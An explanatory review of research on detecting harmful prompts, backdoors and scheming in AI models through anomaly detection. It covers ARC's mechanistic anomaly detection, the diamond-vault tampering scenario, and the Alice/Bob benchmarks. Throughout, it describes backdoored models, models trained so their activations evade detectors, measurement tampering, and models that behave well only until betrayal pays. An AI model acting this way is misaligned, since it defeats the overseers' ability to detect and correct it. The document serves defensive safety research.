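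One study used a variant of Mahalanobis distance that subtracts a second distance, computed as if the activations were uncorrelated. The difference mostly reflects unusual combinations of activation values rather than unusually large or small individual values. Detection improved with model size, and in large models the middle layers worked best. The highest AUROC across all models and layers was about 0.85, from a model with 52 billion parameters. This figure is somewhat optimistic because it was selected as the best of many results.

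Ten examples of harmful requests raised the largest model's AUROC to 0.94. With ten examples, a model with 13 million parameters reached 0.86, about the same as a model 4,000 times its size, the largest, reached without any. But the ten examples came from the same collection as the test, so this experiment doesn't show that they would help against a new kind of attack.

Bai and colleagues considered the detector's generality an advantage, since it doesn't depend on any particular harmful content and should flag anything unlike the ordinary requests. This would suit an assistant with a narrow purpose, such as a coding tool that should ignore other topics. It is a weakness for a general assistant, because the detector could also flag harmless requests on new subjects.

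Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) make a much more ambitious argument in *Trust The Typical*, that safety should come from understanding what is safe instead of listing what is harmful, and that attacks have to depart from ordinary language to work. Their detector, T3, needs no harmful examples. It converts each prompt into vectors with three separate text models, so it doesn't use the activations of the model it protects. It then compares the prompt's neighbourhood with the neighbourhoods of about 40,000 safe prompts.

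Ganguly and colleagues also applied older OOD scores to vectors from one of the text models, and most of the scores did badly. On six datasets of harmful or adversarial prompts, relative Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs between 0.36 and 0.48, so the harmful prompts tended to look more normal than the safe ones. T3 did far better on six datasets of toxic messages and hate speech, with AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.99. On the harmful and adversarial prompts, the better of its two versions had AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.97, but at least one existing filter had a higher AUROC than T3 on four of the six datasets.

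The high figures for toxic messages are hard to interpret because the safe and harmful texts came from different sources. The safe prompts were instructions to assistants, while several of the hate speech datasets consist of social media posts. A detector could separate the two by recognising social media posts, whether or not they were hateful. Message length inflated Saghir's result on spam in a similar way.

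The same problem affects a test in which T3, fitted to English prompts, detected toxic messages in 14 languages with almost the same AUROC in each. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harmful content has a similar geometric signature in every language. But the safe prompts in the comparison came from the English collection they had used to build T3, so a detector that flagged every Japanese message would also have scored well. The test needed harmless messages in each language, just as Akhi's test on encoded attacks needed harmless encoded prompts.

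One of their experiments does use safe prompts that sound dangerous. With the threshold set to catch 95% of harmful prompts, the two versions of T3 wrongly flagged 22% and 25% of the safe ones, and an older OOD score flagged 69% or more. One version of LlamaGuard, the filter trained on known harms, flagged 15%. This suggests a well-designed detector can recognise some harm without examples of it, but with a false alarm rate that few chat services would accept.

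### From unusual inputs to unusual computation

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) looks for unusual reasons behind an output, which don't always come with unusual inputs. The poor record of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection on unfamiliar images therefore doesn't prove that MAD will fail, and some objections to OOD detection apply less strongly to MAD.

One of these is the proof that overlap makes detection impossible. A fixed model computes the same activations every time it gets exactly the same text, apart from small rounding differences. A complete prompt therefore can't trigger normal processing on one occasion and a backdoor on another, so that kind of overlap doesn't arise. Overlap can still occur if the designer compresses the activations, for example by averaging them over all tokens. It also remains when misuse looks identical to legitimate use, as with the nurse and the poisoner.

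The cats and dogs case is also less worrying, because that classifier had no reason to compute anything that separated the two animals, whereas a working backdoor has to leave some trace in the activations. The designer still has to find that trace among thousands of directions without an example, and in Li and colleagues' experiments this was the larger obstacle for transformers. Bai and colleagues' gain from ten examples suggests that it is a serious obstacle in language models too.

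Other difficulties apply fully, including failures in the trusted set and false alarms on harmless novelty. Zhang and colleagues report that existing OOD detectors are easy to compromise and can even give attackers an additional target.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) tested how well an ordinary OOD score detects backdoors. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to reply with a hostile phrase whenever the prompt contained a particular tag. Mahalanobis distance, computed from the model's activations, detected tagged prompts with an AUROC of 0.78 early in training and 0.94 later, when the backdoor worked more reliably. The tag was itself unusual text, however, so part of this success may come from recognising the input rather than the backdoor.

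In a harder version, each prompt included a short biography of the user, and the model gave the hostile reply only if the user was a software engineer. These biographies contain nothing odd, and the AUROC fell to 0.55, although the backdoor worked on 97% of the prompts that should have triggered it. In another test, Keenan and colleagues trained the model to make its activations for triggered and ordinary prompts hard to tell apart. The AUROC was 0.66, and the backdoor worked every time.

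## Mechanistic anomaly detection as an idea

Paul Christiano of ARC proposed mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) in 2022, in joint work with Mark Xu, and explained it with a story about a diamond in a vault.

### The diamond in the vault

Several cameras film the diamond, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. The owner uses these predictions to compare plans for protecting the diamond, and prefers those where the cameras are predicted to still show it. But the cameras could show a diamond because it is there, or because someone has tampered with them or left a fake. The picture is the same in each case, so the owner can't tell which is true by checking the model's output.

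Christiano suggests starting with cases in which the owner is confident that nobody tampered with anything. In these cases the model's predictions contain a very specific pattern, in which millions of pixels form a diamond, the cameras agree from different angles, and the stone looks the same from one frame to the next. Something in the model's calculations must produce this pattern, and that is the normal reason for the diamond to appear safe. If the model simulates physics, for example, the reason might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms.

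Now suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same, but only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. The normal reason, that the arrangement of atoms is stable, no longer applies. It would not apply even if the fake matched the diamond atom for atom. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas here a huge disturbance happened to end in the same arrangement. A detector that tracks reasons could flag the swap without any earlier example of a robbery.

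### What MAD is and how it differs from its neighbours

Christiano's formal version starts with a function f that turns an input x into a number, such as how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe. On a trusted set D, f(x) varies around its average, E[f]. For a new input x*, the detector has to work out how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation on D, and how much comes from new ones. If too much comes from new ones, x* is a mechanistic anomaly. This definition is only as exact as the notion of a mechanism, for which nobody has a complete definition yet.

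Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection differs from MAD in that it looks for unusual inputs. In the interview with Filan, Xu compares ordinary anomaly detection to a factory that measures its products and discards any that are several standard deviations from the average. MAD applies the same idea to a model's reasoning, so the two methods can disagree. A familiar input can trigger a new mechanism, as an unremarkable biography of a software engineer did in Keenan and colleagues' backdoored model. An unusual input can also leave the mechanism unchanged. If someone installs a green lamp in the vault, every pixel changes, but the cameras still show a diamond because light reflects off it. An OOD detector might flag the green picture, while a good MAD detector would not.

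MAD also differs from most interpretability research, which aims to help people understand a network. If researchers could list the parts of a network that matter on trusted data, they could notice when an output depended on a part outside the list, even if they had no idea what any of the parts did. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes explanations that may be as large as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm, rather than a person, would process them. Not having to make the explanations understandable removes one difficult step, but it also means that people may not be able to tell what triggered an alarm.

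### Heuristic arguments

ARC's plan needs a formal notion of explanation, a way to find explanations for real models, and a test of whether an explanation covers a new case. Mathematical proof is too strict to serve as the notion of explanation, because nobody expects to prove that a complicated model will keep predicting a stable diamond. ARC instead proposes heuristic arguments, which are rough calculations that treat quantities as independent until someone points out how they are related.

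Xu gives a small example, in which the vault has a camera and a scale. On the trusted examples, each of them registers a diamond half of the time. If the two were independent, both would register one in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases. In fact both do so in 50% of cases, so the estimate needs a correction:

P(both) = P(camera) × P(scale) + covariance = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

The heuristic argument is the correction together with the reason for it, which is that one diamond affects both sensors. Unlike a proof, it can be revised. If someone finds another connection, such as a power cut that disables both sensors, they can add it and the estimate improves.

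One can apply the same method to a neural network by estimating the average of each activation from the averages in the layer before. Xu points out that the simplest version soon goes wrong. If a quantity is +1 half the time and −1 the other half, its average is 0. Treating it as independent of itself gives 0 × 0 = 0 for the average of its square, which is actually 1. Tracking variances fixes this error, and tracking covariances and more complicated relationships fixes others. ARC calls the general method cumulant propagation, after cumulants, the statistics that describe these relationships.

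### Testing a new case

Suppose that researchers have found an explanation for why the diamond usually appears safe, and that it contains several separate reasons. They don't know which reasons are bad, but they prepared the trusted set carefully enough to believe that the bad ones together account for at most a small share, ε, of the cases. Christiano calls a set of reasons S "plausibly good" if it explains almost everything that happened on the trusted set:

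(sum of pₖ over the reasons in S) ≥ (1 − ε) × (sum of pₖ over all reasons),

where pₖ is how often reason k occurs. For a new case, the detector looks for the plausibly good set that explains the least of it. If some plausibly good set fails to explain the case, the detector assumes the worst and raises an alarm.

Suppose ε is 0.1% and the diamond can appear safe for three reasons. Nobody touched it in 60% of the trusted cases, a guard cleaned it and put it back in 39.95%, and someone fooled the cameras in 0.05%.

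- If a guard cleaned the diamond in the new case, the detector can't leave that reason out, because the other two explain only 60.05% of the trusted cases. The case passes.
- If someone fooled the cameras, the detector can leave that reason out, because the other two explain 99.95%, more than the required 99.9%. Nothing in the remaining set explains the new case, so the detector raises an alarm.

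The detector doesn't need to know that the third reason involves tampering. But each reason has to be kept or dropped as a whole, like a term in a sum. If the detector could pick out individual cases, it could always exclude the one in question, and every case would raise an alarm.

### Many normal reasons

Real models probably contain thousands of overlapping rules of thumb rather than three separate reasons. Christiano considers an extreme case where ε is one in a billion and a billion equally common reasons explain why objects stay where they are. The detector can then leave out any one of them, so it can't distinguish an ordinary case from tampering. The same thing happens if ε is 0.1% and there are 2,000 reasons, each with a share of 0.05%.

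He considers these false alarms mild and manageable. One remedy is a smaller ε, which requires a cleaner trusted set. Another is to have the AI choose plans whose reasons for success occur about as often as they did on the trusted set, so that no single rare reason dominates.

The false alarm rate depends on the model. If each case has one reason, the rate is the combined share of all harmless reasons rarer than ε. With ε at 0.1%, a thousand harmless reasons with a share of 0.01% each would produce false alarms on 10% of ordinary cases. If much of a language model's behaviour comes from rarely used mechanisms, as seems plausible, the trusted set would have to be extremely clean.

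### Rare but harmless reasons

A harder problem, mentioned earlier, is that stopping the first thief can look as suspicious as tampering with the cameras. In Xu's summary, the owner wants the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason but to remain in the vault for any reason, including a clever defence nobody had seen before.

Christiano doubts that this problem has a solution with only one sensor. With two, the detector can use the fact that a real diamond affects both. Suppose that each sensor also switches on by mistake in one case in 1,000, independently of the other. Both then switch on by mistake in only one case in a million. An explanation can therefore leave out double mistakes and still cover more than 99.9% of the trusted cases in which both sensors were on. But it must include the link from a real diamond to both sensors being on, because that link explains nearly all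 of those cases.

Xu illustrates the test with five levers that cost $1 each to pull. Pulling the first three builds a wall that stops the robber. The fourth and fifth each switch on one of the two sensors. The wall costs $3 and tampering costs $2, so an AI that looks for the cheapest way to switch on both sensors will tamper. The detector then searches for an explanation that accounts for each sensor's reading separately but not for both readings together.

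- If the AI built the wall, no such explanation exists. Each reading depends on the diamond being there, and the link from the diamond to the joint reading has to stay. The plan passes.
- If the AI pulled the fourth and fifth levers, such an explanation does exist, because it can leave out the link from two separate faults to a joint reading. The detector rejects the plan.

This is possible because a heuristic argument estimates the joint reading separately and doesn't have to make every obvious deduction, even that two sensors that are both on are on together.

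Filan objected that the AI's wish to make the diamond appear safe is a single cause of both readings, much as a real diamond is. Xu replied that a detailed explanation would have to include the AI's actual actions, which affect each sensor separately, although he found this part of the proposal confusing. The former ARC researcher raises a similar objection, using the example of an AI that hires people to tamper with the cameras. Tampering that is only half done leaves the cameras in disagreement, but a hiring process that stops halfway may result in no tampering.

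He also describes the opposite mistake, in which an honest defence looks like tampering. Suppose a robber attacks the cameras and the AI defends them. If one ignores half of the AI's work, some cameras show the robber's false picture and others show the truth, just as they might if the AI had tampered with them. As of 2025, ARC acknowledged this weakness but had no solution. The two-sensor test was still a sketch that depended on an unfinished theory of explanations.

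For some uses, the detector doesn't have to solve this problem. If the worry is that a model will suddenly turn against its developers, Christiano thinks it may be enough to flag every new mechanism and have people review the flagged cases.

### A model that schemes for its usual reasons

Xu's answer about the model that waits for day 50 can be extended to any model that behaves well only to gain power later. A complete explanation of that model's good behaviour has to include why behaving well served its goals, which was that the model believed it could not yet get away with betrayal. The model held this belief throughout the trusted set, so when the belief changes, the old explanation no longer holds.

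The reply is persuasive for this example, but it again depends on how detailed the explanation is. The explanation must mention the belief about betrayal but leave out most other facts that happened to be constant in training, or the detector will flag anything new. The former ARC researcher doubts that a suitable level of detail exists.

ARC's researchers often avoid the question by assuming that they have a slow model they trust and a fast one they don't. An anomaly is then any case in which the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would have given. The detector has to recognise these cases about as quickly as the fast model runs, without running the slow one. This makes the goal precise, but the former ARC researcher doubts that it makes the problem much easier. For instance, a strong chess program and a search of every possible continuation will often choose the same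 move, but their calculations have almost nothing in common, so comparing them step by step would not reveal when the program was playing to lose.

### When a backdoor can be detected

Backdoors are easier to analyse because the attacker creates a second mechanism on purpose. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a game about functions that output 0 or 1. Both players know which class the functions come from, such as all networks with a given architecture.

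1. The attacker chooses what ordinary inputs look like and picks an original function, f.
2. Chance selects one of the ordinary inputs as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function, f*, which must disagree with f on the trigger but on no more than a share q of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The defender can fully inspect the function it is given but never sees the other one. The trigger must be chosen at random. If attackers could choose it, they could take two functions that differ on a single input, and the defender would have no way to tell which was the original.

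With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost always if q is small compared with 1/d, but not otherwise. Here d is the VC dimension of the class, a measure of its flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function that produces each possible pattern of answers. For neural networks, d is similar to the number of parameters.

The defender trains a new function on random inputs labelled by the suspicious one, repeats this many times, and takes a vote among the new functions' outputs on the input in question. The random inputs rarely include any on which the backdoor changes the output, so the new functions tend to learn the original behaviour. If the result of the vote differs from the suspicious function's output, the defender reports a backdoor. For example, if d is a million and the backdoor changes the output on one input in a billion, each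 new function can use about 200 million examples, and the proof implies that the defender loses at most about 1.5% of games.

This method is far too slow to run exactly, so Christiano and colleagues ask what a defender can do in a reasonable time. A defender can efficiently detect backdoors in any class of functions that can be learned efficiently. But they prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for the class of all circuits of manageable size, which can express roughly what neural networks can. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions. In it, the attacker changes the circuit's answer to one input and then scrambles the circuit so that nobody can find the change. So although ARC expects that seeing the trigger as it arrives will help a great deal in practice, it doesn't guarantee that an efficient defender can detect the backdoor in the worst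 case.

### A defence that looks at the mechanism

Decision trees are a simpler class of functions in which the defender can do well by looking at how the function reached its answer. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a "leaf" that holds the answer. The defender counts the tests applied to the given input and reports a backdoor if there were too many.

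An example with trees of at most 1,000 leaves and inputs of random bits shows why this works. A random input has at most a 1/2³⁰ chance of reaching any particular leaf that takes 30 or more questions to reach, so its chance of reaching any of the tree's leaves that late is less than one in a million. The original tree therefore almost certainly answers the trigger in fewer than 30 questions. If the backdoored tree did too, the two trees together would check fewer than 60 bits of the trigger. They would then disagree on every input that matches the trigger on those bits, and more than one input in 2⁶⁰ does. A backdoor that alters a smaller share of inputs therefore needs 30 or more questions to answer the trigger, and the defender will notice this.

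This takes no longer than running the tree once and needs no examples. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it uses the structure of the calculation instead of comparing the function's answers with those of other functions.

An obvious extension, checking every part of a network for local patterns that are rare on ordinary inputs, might miss some anomalies. Thomas Read found a counterexample for formulas built from AND and OR operations. His formula has a backdoor that changes the answer for exactly one input, yet every operation in it receives each possible combination of values at least one-eighth of the time, so a detector that examined the operations separately would find nothing unusual. Written in another form, the same formula contains a part that switches on for only a tiny fraction of inputs. A good detector may therefore have to reorganise a calculation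 before it can find the anomaly, and methods that score activations one at a time may miss it.

The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* considers how much of this applies to a model that schemes. The biggest difference is that a scheming model decides when to misbehave after reasoning about whether it is still in training, rather than responding to a randomly chosen trigger. The voting method is unlikely to help, because new models trained on the scheming model's answers might learn to scheme for whatever reason it did.

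A mechanistic defence seems more promising, because it could respond to the change in the model's reasoning about its situation. Developers also have information that the defender in the game lacks. The attacker in the proof uses a secret key to build the scrambled circuit, and anyone with the key could easily spot the trigger. Developers who record the whole training process may have something like this key, although nobody has shown how to use it.

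### From anomalies to estimates, 2025 and 2026

In 2023 Xu told Filan that the programme's most likely outcome was "we just get nothing". Since then ARC has concentrated on the earlier step of explaining what networks do. In 2025 it set itself a more concrete test, which was to estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs would, using the same amount of computation. The matching sampling principle is ARC's name for the belief that this is always possible given a suitable explanation.

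*Competing with sampling* shows why this could matter for rare failures. Suppose a disaster happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. The probability of disaster is then 10⁻¹⁸, and a tester running the model on random inputs would need about 10¹⁸ runs to measure it. Someone who knew the structure could estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them, which takes about three million runs.

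ARC wants its estimates to be mechanistic, which means that they must not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, a crude heuristic argument gives an average output of 0, and a hundred tests all give 1. An ordinary statistician would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimate would be about 0.0001, because the tests establish the outputs for only those hundred inputs and give no structural reason to revise the estimate of 0 for the others. This caution makes sense for a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, since its tested behaviour is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

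ARC has made progress on simple networks. *Competing with sampling* reported partial results for two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) applies cumulant propagation to plain networks with random weights, and its experiments include networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. The method beat random sampling both in theory and in practice, and its advantage was larger for rarer outputs. But random networks haven't learned anything, so they contain none of the structure that an explanation of a language model would have to describe.

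*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 personal overview by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), lists MAD as an optional ingredient that is "mostly on the back burner". According to the overview, nobody has turned the central hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture or produced serious evidence for it, although many at ARC remain optimistic.

Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives the organisation about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems broadly surpass people and make its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but sees less than a 50% chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. If the programme fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that this will be clear within six to twelve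 months. He still believes that explanations would let developers judge a model by the causes of its behaviour, as in the vault example, but he has spent little time on this recently because he thinks finding any explanation is probably the main obstacle.

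## Mechanistic anomaly detection put to the test

To test a method for detecting when a model answers for unusual reasons, researchers need a model that sometimes does so, and they need to know when. Nobody can reliably obtain models that deceive people of their own accord, as Keenan and colleagues point out, so researchers build models with a known fault instead. In a research agenda on the forum LessWrong, Erik Jenner raises the main worry about such tests, that they may all be poor proxies for realistic cases.

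### Fooling the measurements

An early test, *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), turned the story of the diamond in the vault into short Python programs. In each program, a "protector" and a "robber" act on a list that starts out containing a diamond. Three measurements check the list's greatest shine, its greatest hardness, and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In some programs the diamond is gone but all three checks still succeed. For example, the protector may have replaced the shine check with one that always returns the right number, while a rock as hard as a diamond remains in the list.

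Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the measurements, then tried to use its activations to tell real diamonds from faked ones. The trusted programs contained only 29 simple kinds of action, none of which could fool the checks. The untrusted programs could also contain 76 other kinds, whether or not the diamond survived, so a detector that flagged everything unfamiliar would have failed.

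One of the best techniques trained a probe on programs in which the measurements disagreed. If two checks detect a diamond and the third doesn't, something has probably interfered with them. A probe that learns to recognise these failed attempts at interference may also recognise successful ones. With a model of 350 million parameters, the probe had an AUROC of 0.93. It did about as well on programs built from kinds of action that Roger and colleagues had left out of the training data.

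Roger and colleagues also built a dataset closer to everyday work, in which the model had to spot incorrect functions that pass all their tests. No technique beat the simplest baselines on this dataset. This may be because the data contained no strong evidence of botched tampering, or because the task was difficult for the models they used. They used fixed datasets, so nothing in the experiment was trying to evade detection.

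### Alice and Bob

Later in 2023, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, by Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, introduced the test that most later work on language models has used. They gave models extra training on questions with two possible answers. The models learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice, and to follow a faulty rule if it contained Bob. In addition problems, Bob increases the first digit of the sum by one, so he accepts 12 + 14 = 36 as correct. Asked whether a city is in the Northern hemisphere, he says yes if it lies east of Greenwich. He calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words. These rules often give the right answer, so Bob's answers alone don't always show that the model is following a faulty rule.

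Mallen and colleagues fitted their detector only to Alice's answers on the easiest quarter of the questions, then tested whether it could tell Bob from Alice on the hardest quarter. This imitates a situation where people can check a model's work only on easy problems. They trained a probe at each layer to predict the answer, which gave each question a list of numbers, one per layer. They then measured each new list's Mahalanobis distance from the trusted lists. With the best probes, the AUROC averaged 0.95 and was close to 1 on most datasets where the model had learned to treat the two names differently.

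However, every trusted prompt contained the word "Alice" and every anomalous prompt lacked it. A detector could therefore get this result simply by flagging prompts without that name, whether or not the model was reasoning differently.

Johnston and colleagues, mostly at the research group EleutherAI, removed this shortcut in their 2025 paper. They paired 16 Alice-like names with correct answers and 16 Bob-like names with answers that follow the faulty rule. For each dataset, they trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B and of Llama 3.1 8B on all the names and all levels of difficulty. The trusted set contained easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained hard questions with the other 12 Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like names, so the detector had seen none of the names or questions before.

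In the original version, an unfamiliar name always indicated an anomaly. In the new version, normal test prompts also have unfamiliar names, so the detector has to use what the twelve new Alice-like names share with the four old ones, which is only what the model learned about them in training. With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, the change improved detection only on modular addition and in many cases made it much worse. In a progress update before the paper, EleutherAI reported that the 2023 method also performed worse, which was surprising because a good probe for the answer should ignore the name.

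### Near-perfect on arithmetic, near chance elsewhere

With trusted data only, Mahalanobis distance on activations had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. Almost none of the individual datasets had a score near the Llama average. The mean was 0.99 on the five arithmetic datasets and 0.49, no better than guessing, on the other five.

The table shows results for the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated an activation vector is with how isolated its nearest neighbours are. This method did slightly better than Mahalanobis distance on both models.

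| Dataset | Question | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Is this sum correct? | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | Is this difference correct? | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | Is this product correct? | 0.993 | 0.919 |
| Modular addition | Is this sum correct on a "clock"? | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | Is this square correct? | not reported | 0.915 |
| Population | Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | 0.987 | 0.581 |
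| Hemisphere | Is this city in the Northern hemisphere? | 0.846 | 0.583 |
| Sentiment | Is this review positive or negative? | 0.658 | 0.488 |
| SciQ | Is this answer to a science question right? | 0.619 | 0.572 |
| NLI | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | 0.513 | 0.558 |

Some of Llama's low scores have causes other than the detector. On hemisphere, SciQ and NLI, Llama never properly learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name, so there was little to detect. These datasets still count towards the average of 0.741, which would be 0.86 without them. A separate problem is that in SciQ and population, the right answer is almost always "true" for the easy questions and "false" for the hard ones. The hard questions therefore differed greatly from the easy ones used to fit the detector, in a way unrelated to Bob.

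Llama's results on sentiment are harder to excuse, because the model clearly learned Bob's rule there and the detector still couldn't distinguish Bob from Alice. In a second update, EleutherAI concluded that models may develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably catch.

In modular addition, the detector told the two kinds of name apart almost perfectly, even though Mistral hardly changed its answers for Bob-like names. The detector had apparently found a difference in how the model represented the names, not in how it did the sums. The same could be true of the other successes.

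Results on questions where both rules give the same answer don't settle this. Mahalanobis distance on Mistral had an average AUROC of 0.828 on those questions, compared with 0.790 where the answers differ. This could mean that the detector flags bad reasons behind good answers, as mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is supposed to do, but a detector that only recognised which group a name belonged to would produce this result too.

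### Why the detectors agreed

Johnston and colleagues tried many other detectors, and most succeeded and failed in the same cases. Across datasets and layers, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with that of a count of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features absent from the trusted set.

The likely reason is that all of these detectors depend on how far apart the two groups lie in the model's activations. Johnston and colleagues measured this as

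separation = |mean for Alice − mean for Bob|² / (total variance of the activations).

No detector did well where the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly where it was above 0.1. SciQ was the main exception.

A rough calculation shows why such small numbers can matter. Suppose the activations vary independently in 4,096 directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The total variance is 4,096, so a separation of 0.01 puts the two means 6.4 standard deviations apart. A probe trained on labelled examples of both groups would separate them almost perfectly. Mahalanobis distance would have an AUROC of only about 0.63, because it adds up squared departures in all 4,096 directions. This sum has a standard deviation of about 90 across normal examples, more than twice the 41 that the shift adds. At a separation of 0.1, the shift adds 410 and the AUROC rises above 0.99.

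The exact figures don't carry over to real activations, which vary far more in some directions than in others. But the calculation shows how a detector can miss a difference that is clearly there, as Li and colleagues found with image classifiers. A different distance formula is unlikely to help much if it also gives weight to thousands of irrelevant directions.

Johnston and colleagues had more varied results with attribution, which measures how parts of the model affect the answer. They estimated how the model's preference between "yes" and "no" would change if they replaced the output of each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention step) with its average. Attribution seems closer to the idea of a mechanism, and its correlation with Mahalanobis distance on activations was only 0.60. On Mistral's NLI dataset, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.957 with attribution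 and 0.513 with activations.

Attribution was no better than activations on average, though, and combining the two in simple ways didn't help. A developer with only trusted data also couldn't have known that NLI was the dataset to use attribution on.

The attribution detectors may have examined the wrong parts of the model. In its first update, EleutherAI took pairs of prompts identical except for the name and swapped activations between them. On several datasets, a single connection between the last two layers seemed to play a large role in switching from Alice's behaviour to Bob's. It linked the parts of those layers that process each token separately, so a method that replaces only attention heads could not have found it. The experiment needed examples of Bob's behaviour, so swapping activations this way can't serve as a detector, but the result suggests that there was a mechanism to find.

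Two other methods performed poorly even on Mistral. A probe trained to distinguish common misconceptions from true statements had an average AUROC of 0.642. The other method repeated each question after suggesting that the answer might be no, and measured how much the model's answer changed. Its AUROC was 0.506, no better than guessing.

### What EleutherAI hoped for

EleutherAI's first round of experiments was encouraging. On Mistral, the best detector that used only trusted data had an average AUROC of 0.87, and one that also used the unlabeled test cases averaged 0.94. The researchers wanted values very close to 1 on every dataset, and hoped that SAEs would help by separating the concepts that Alice and Bob use. They had set Llama aside as a final check on methods developed with Mistral.

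The detector with access to test cases looks for directions in which those cases vary more than the trusted examples do. This works well when many anomalies share a cause, as they do here, where Bob always follows the same rule. EleutherAI noted that the advantage could disappear if every anomaly were of a new kind. A developer who needs to stop the first failure also can't let a batch of them accumulate for the detector to use.

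The second update reported that every method, including the one that could study the test cases, did poorly on Llama's non-arithmetic datasets. SAEs performed about as well as plain Mahalanobis distance, as did normalising flows, which are networks that transform complicated data into a simple, known distribution. EleutherAI called the results discouraging and gave MAD a lower priority until someone had a substantially new approach.

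Llama was the more capable of the two models, so detection may get harder as models improve. Bai and colleagues had found that it got easier when they used activations to detect harmful requests. Johnston and colleagues point out that two models are too few to establish a trend. They think that simple detectors may be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses need better detectors and more realistic tests.

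### Functional attribution

In 2026, Keenan and colleagues proposed a substantially different method called functional attribution. It tests whether the model's answer depends on the same weights as its answers to trusted examples, rather than comparing activations. Weights are the numbers that the model learned in training.

Suppose an image classifier recognises aeroplanes partly by their wings, but also has a backdoor that makes it answer "aeroplane" whenever a picture contains a small checkerboard. Slightly damaging the weights that detect wings will make it less sure about all ordinary pictures of aeroplanes, but will hardly affect its confidence in pictures with the checkerboard. Damaging the weights that detect the checkerboard will affect only the pictures that contain one. One can therefore look for answers in which the classifier's confidence doesn't rise and fall with its confidence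 in its answers on trusted pictures.

The method has four steps:

1. Run the model normally on each trusted example and on the new case, and record its answers.
2. Change all the weights slightly and at random, many times over.
3. After each change, record the loss for every example. The loss measures how unlikely the changed model finds the original answer, so nobody needs to know the correct one.
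4. Compare the new case's list of losses with the list for each trusted example. If they don't move together, flag the case.

The changes in the second step are not completely random, since arbitrary damage would soon ruin the model. Each step follows the rule

new w = w − (ε/2) × [a × (gradient of the loss on trusted data) + γ × (w − w*)] + √ε × noise.

Here w stands for the current weights, w* for the original weights, and ε for the step size. The noise changes the weights at random. The gradient term, with strength a, keeps the model good at trusted tasks, and the last term in the brackets pulls the weights back towards their original values with strength γ. Keenan and colleagues used one part of their trusted data for these steps and another part for the comparison.

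The basic score for a new case x is the average correlation:

score(x) = (1/n) × (sum over trusted examples z of corr(losses of z, losses of x)).

For example, suppose the losses on a trusted example after three changes are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. A normal case with losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 has a correlation of 1 with it. A case with losses of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5 has a correlation of 0. A low average correlation means the trusted examples don't account for the model's answer. The method uses correlation because losses on anomalous cases often vary widely, and this variation would dominate a measure that depended on its size.

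### The argument from flat directions

Keenan and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect low correlations for backdoors. Moving the weights slightly in a sharp direction raises the loss on trusted data considerably, while an equally small move in a flat direction has little effect on it.

An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the model to keep working normally, or ordinary testing would reveal that something is wrong. The backdoor should therefore depend mostly on flat directions, where the attacker can change weights without harming normal behaviour. Normal answers depend more on the sharp ones. For small changes, the covariance between the losses of two examples is approximately

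cov(z, x) ≈ sum over directions i of gᵢ(z) × gᵢ(x) / (βλᵢ + γ),

where gᵢ(z) is how quickly the loss on z changes in direction i, λᵢ is how sharp that direction is, and β is a constant. If z depends only on sharp directions and x only on flat ones, at least one factor is zero in every term, so the covariance is zero.

In practice the two kinds of dependence overlap. Keenan and colleagues measured the overlap in a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough that they could calculate every direction. They first trained it to read handwritten digits and then added a backdoor. The 208 sharpest directions accounted for 90% of the squared gradient for normal images, but reaching 90% took 1,605 directions for images with the trigger. The theory gives a quantity that must exceed 1 for detection to succeed, and its value was 1.15, only modestly above that threshold. The derivation also uses an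 approximation that is not strictly valid for real neural networks, as Keenan and colleagues acknowledge.

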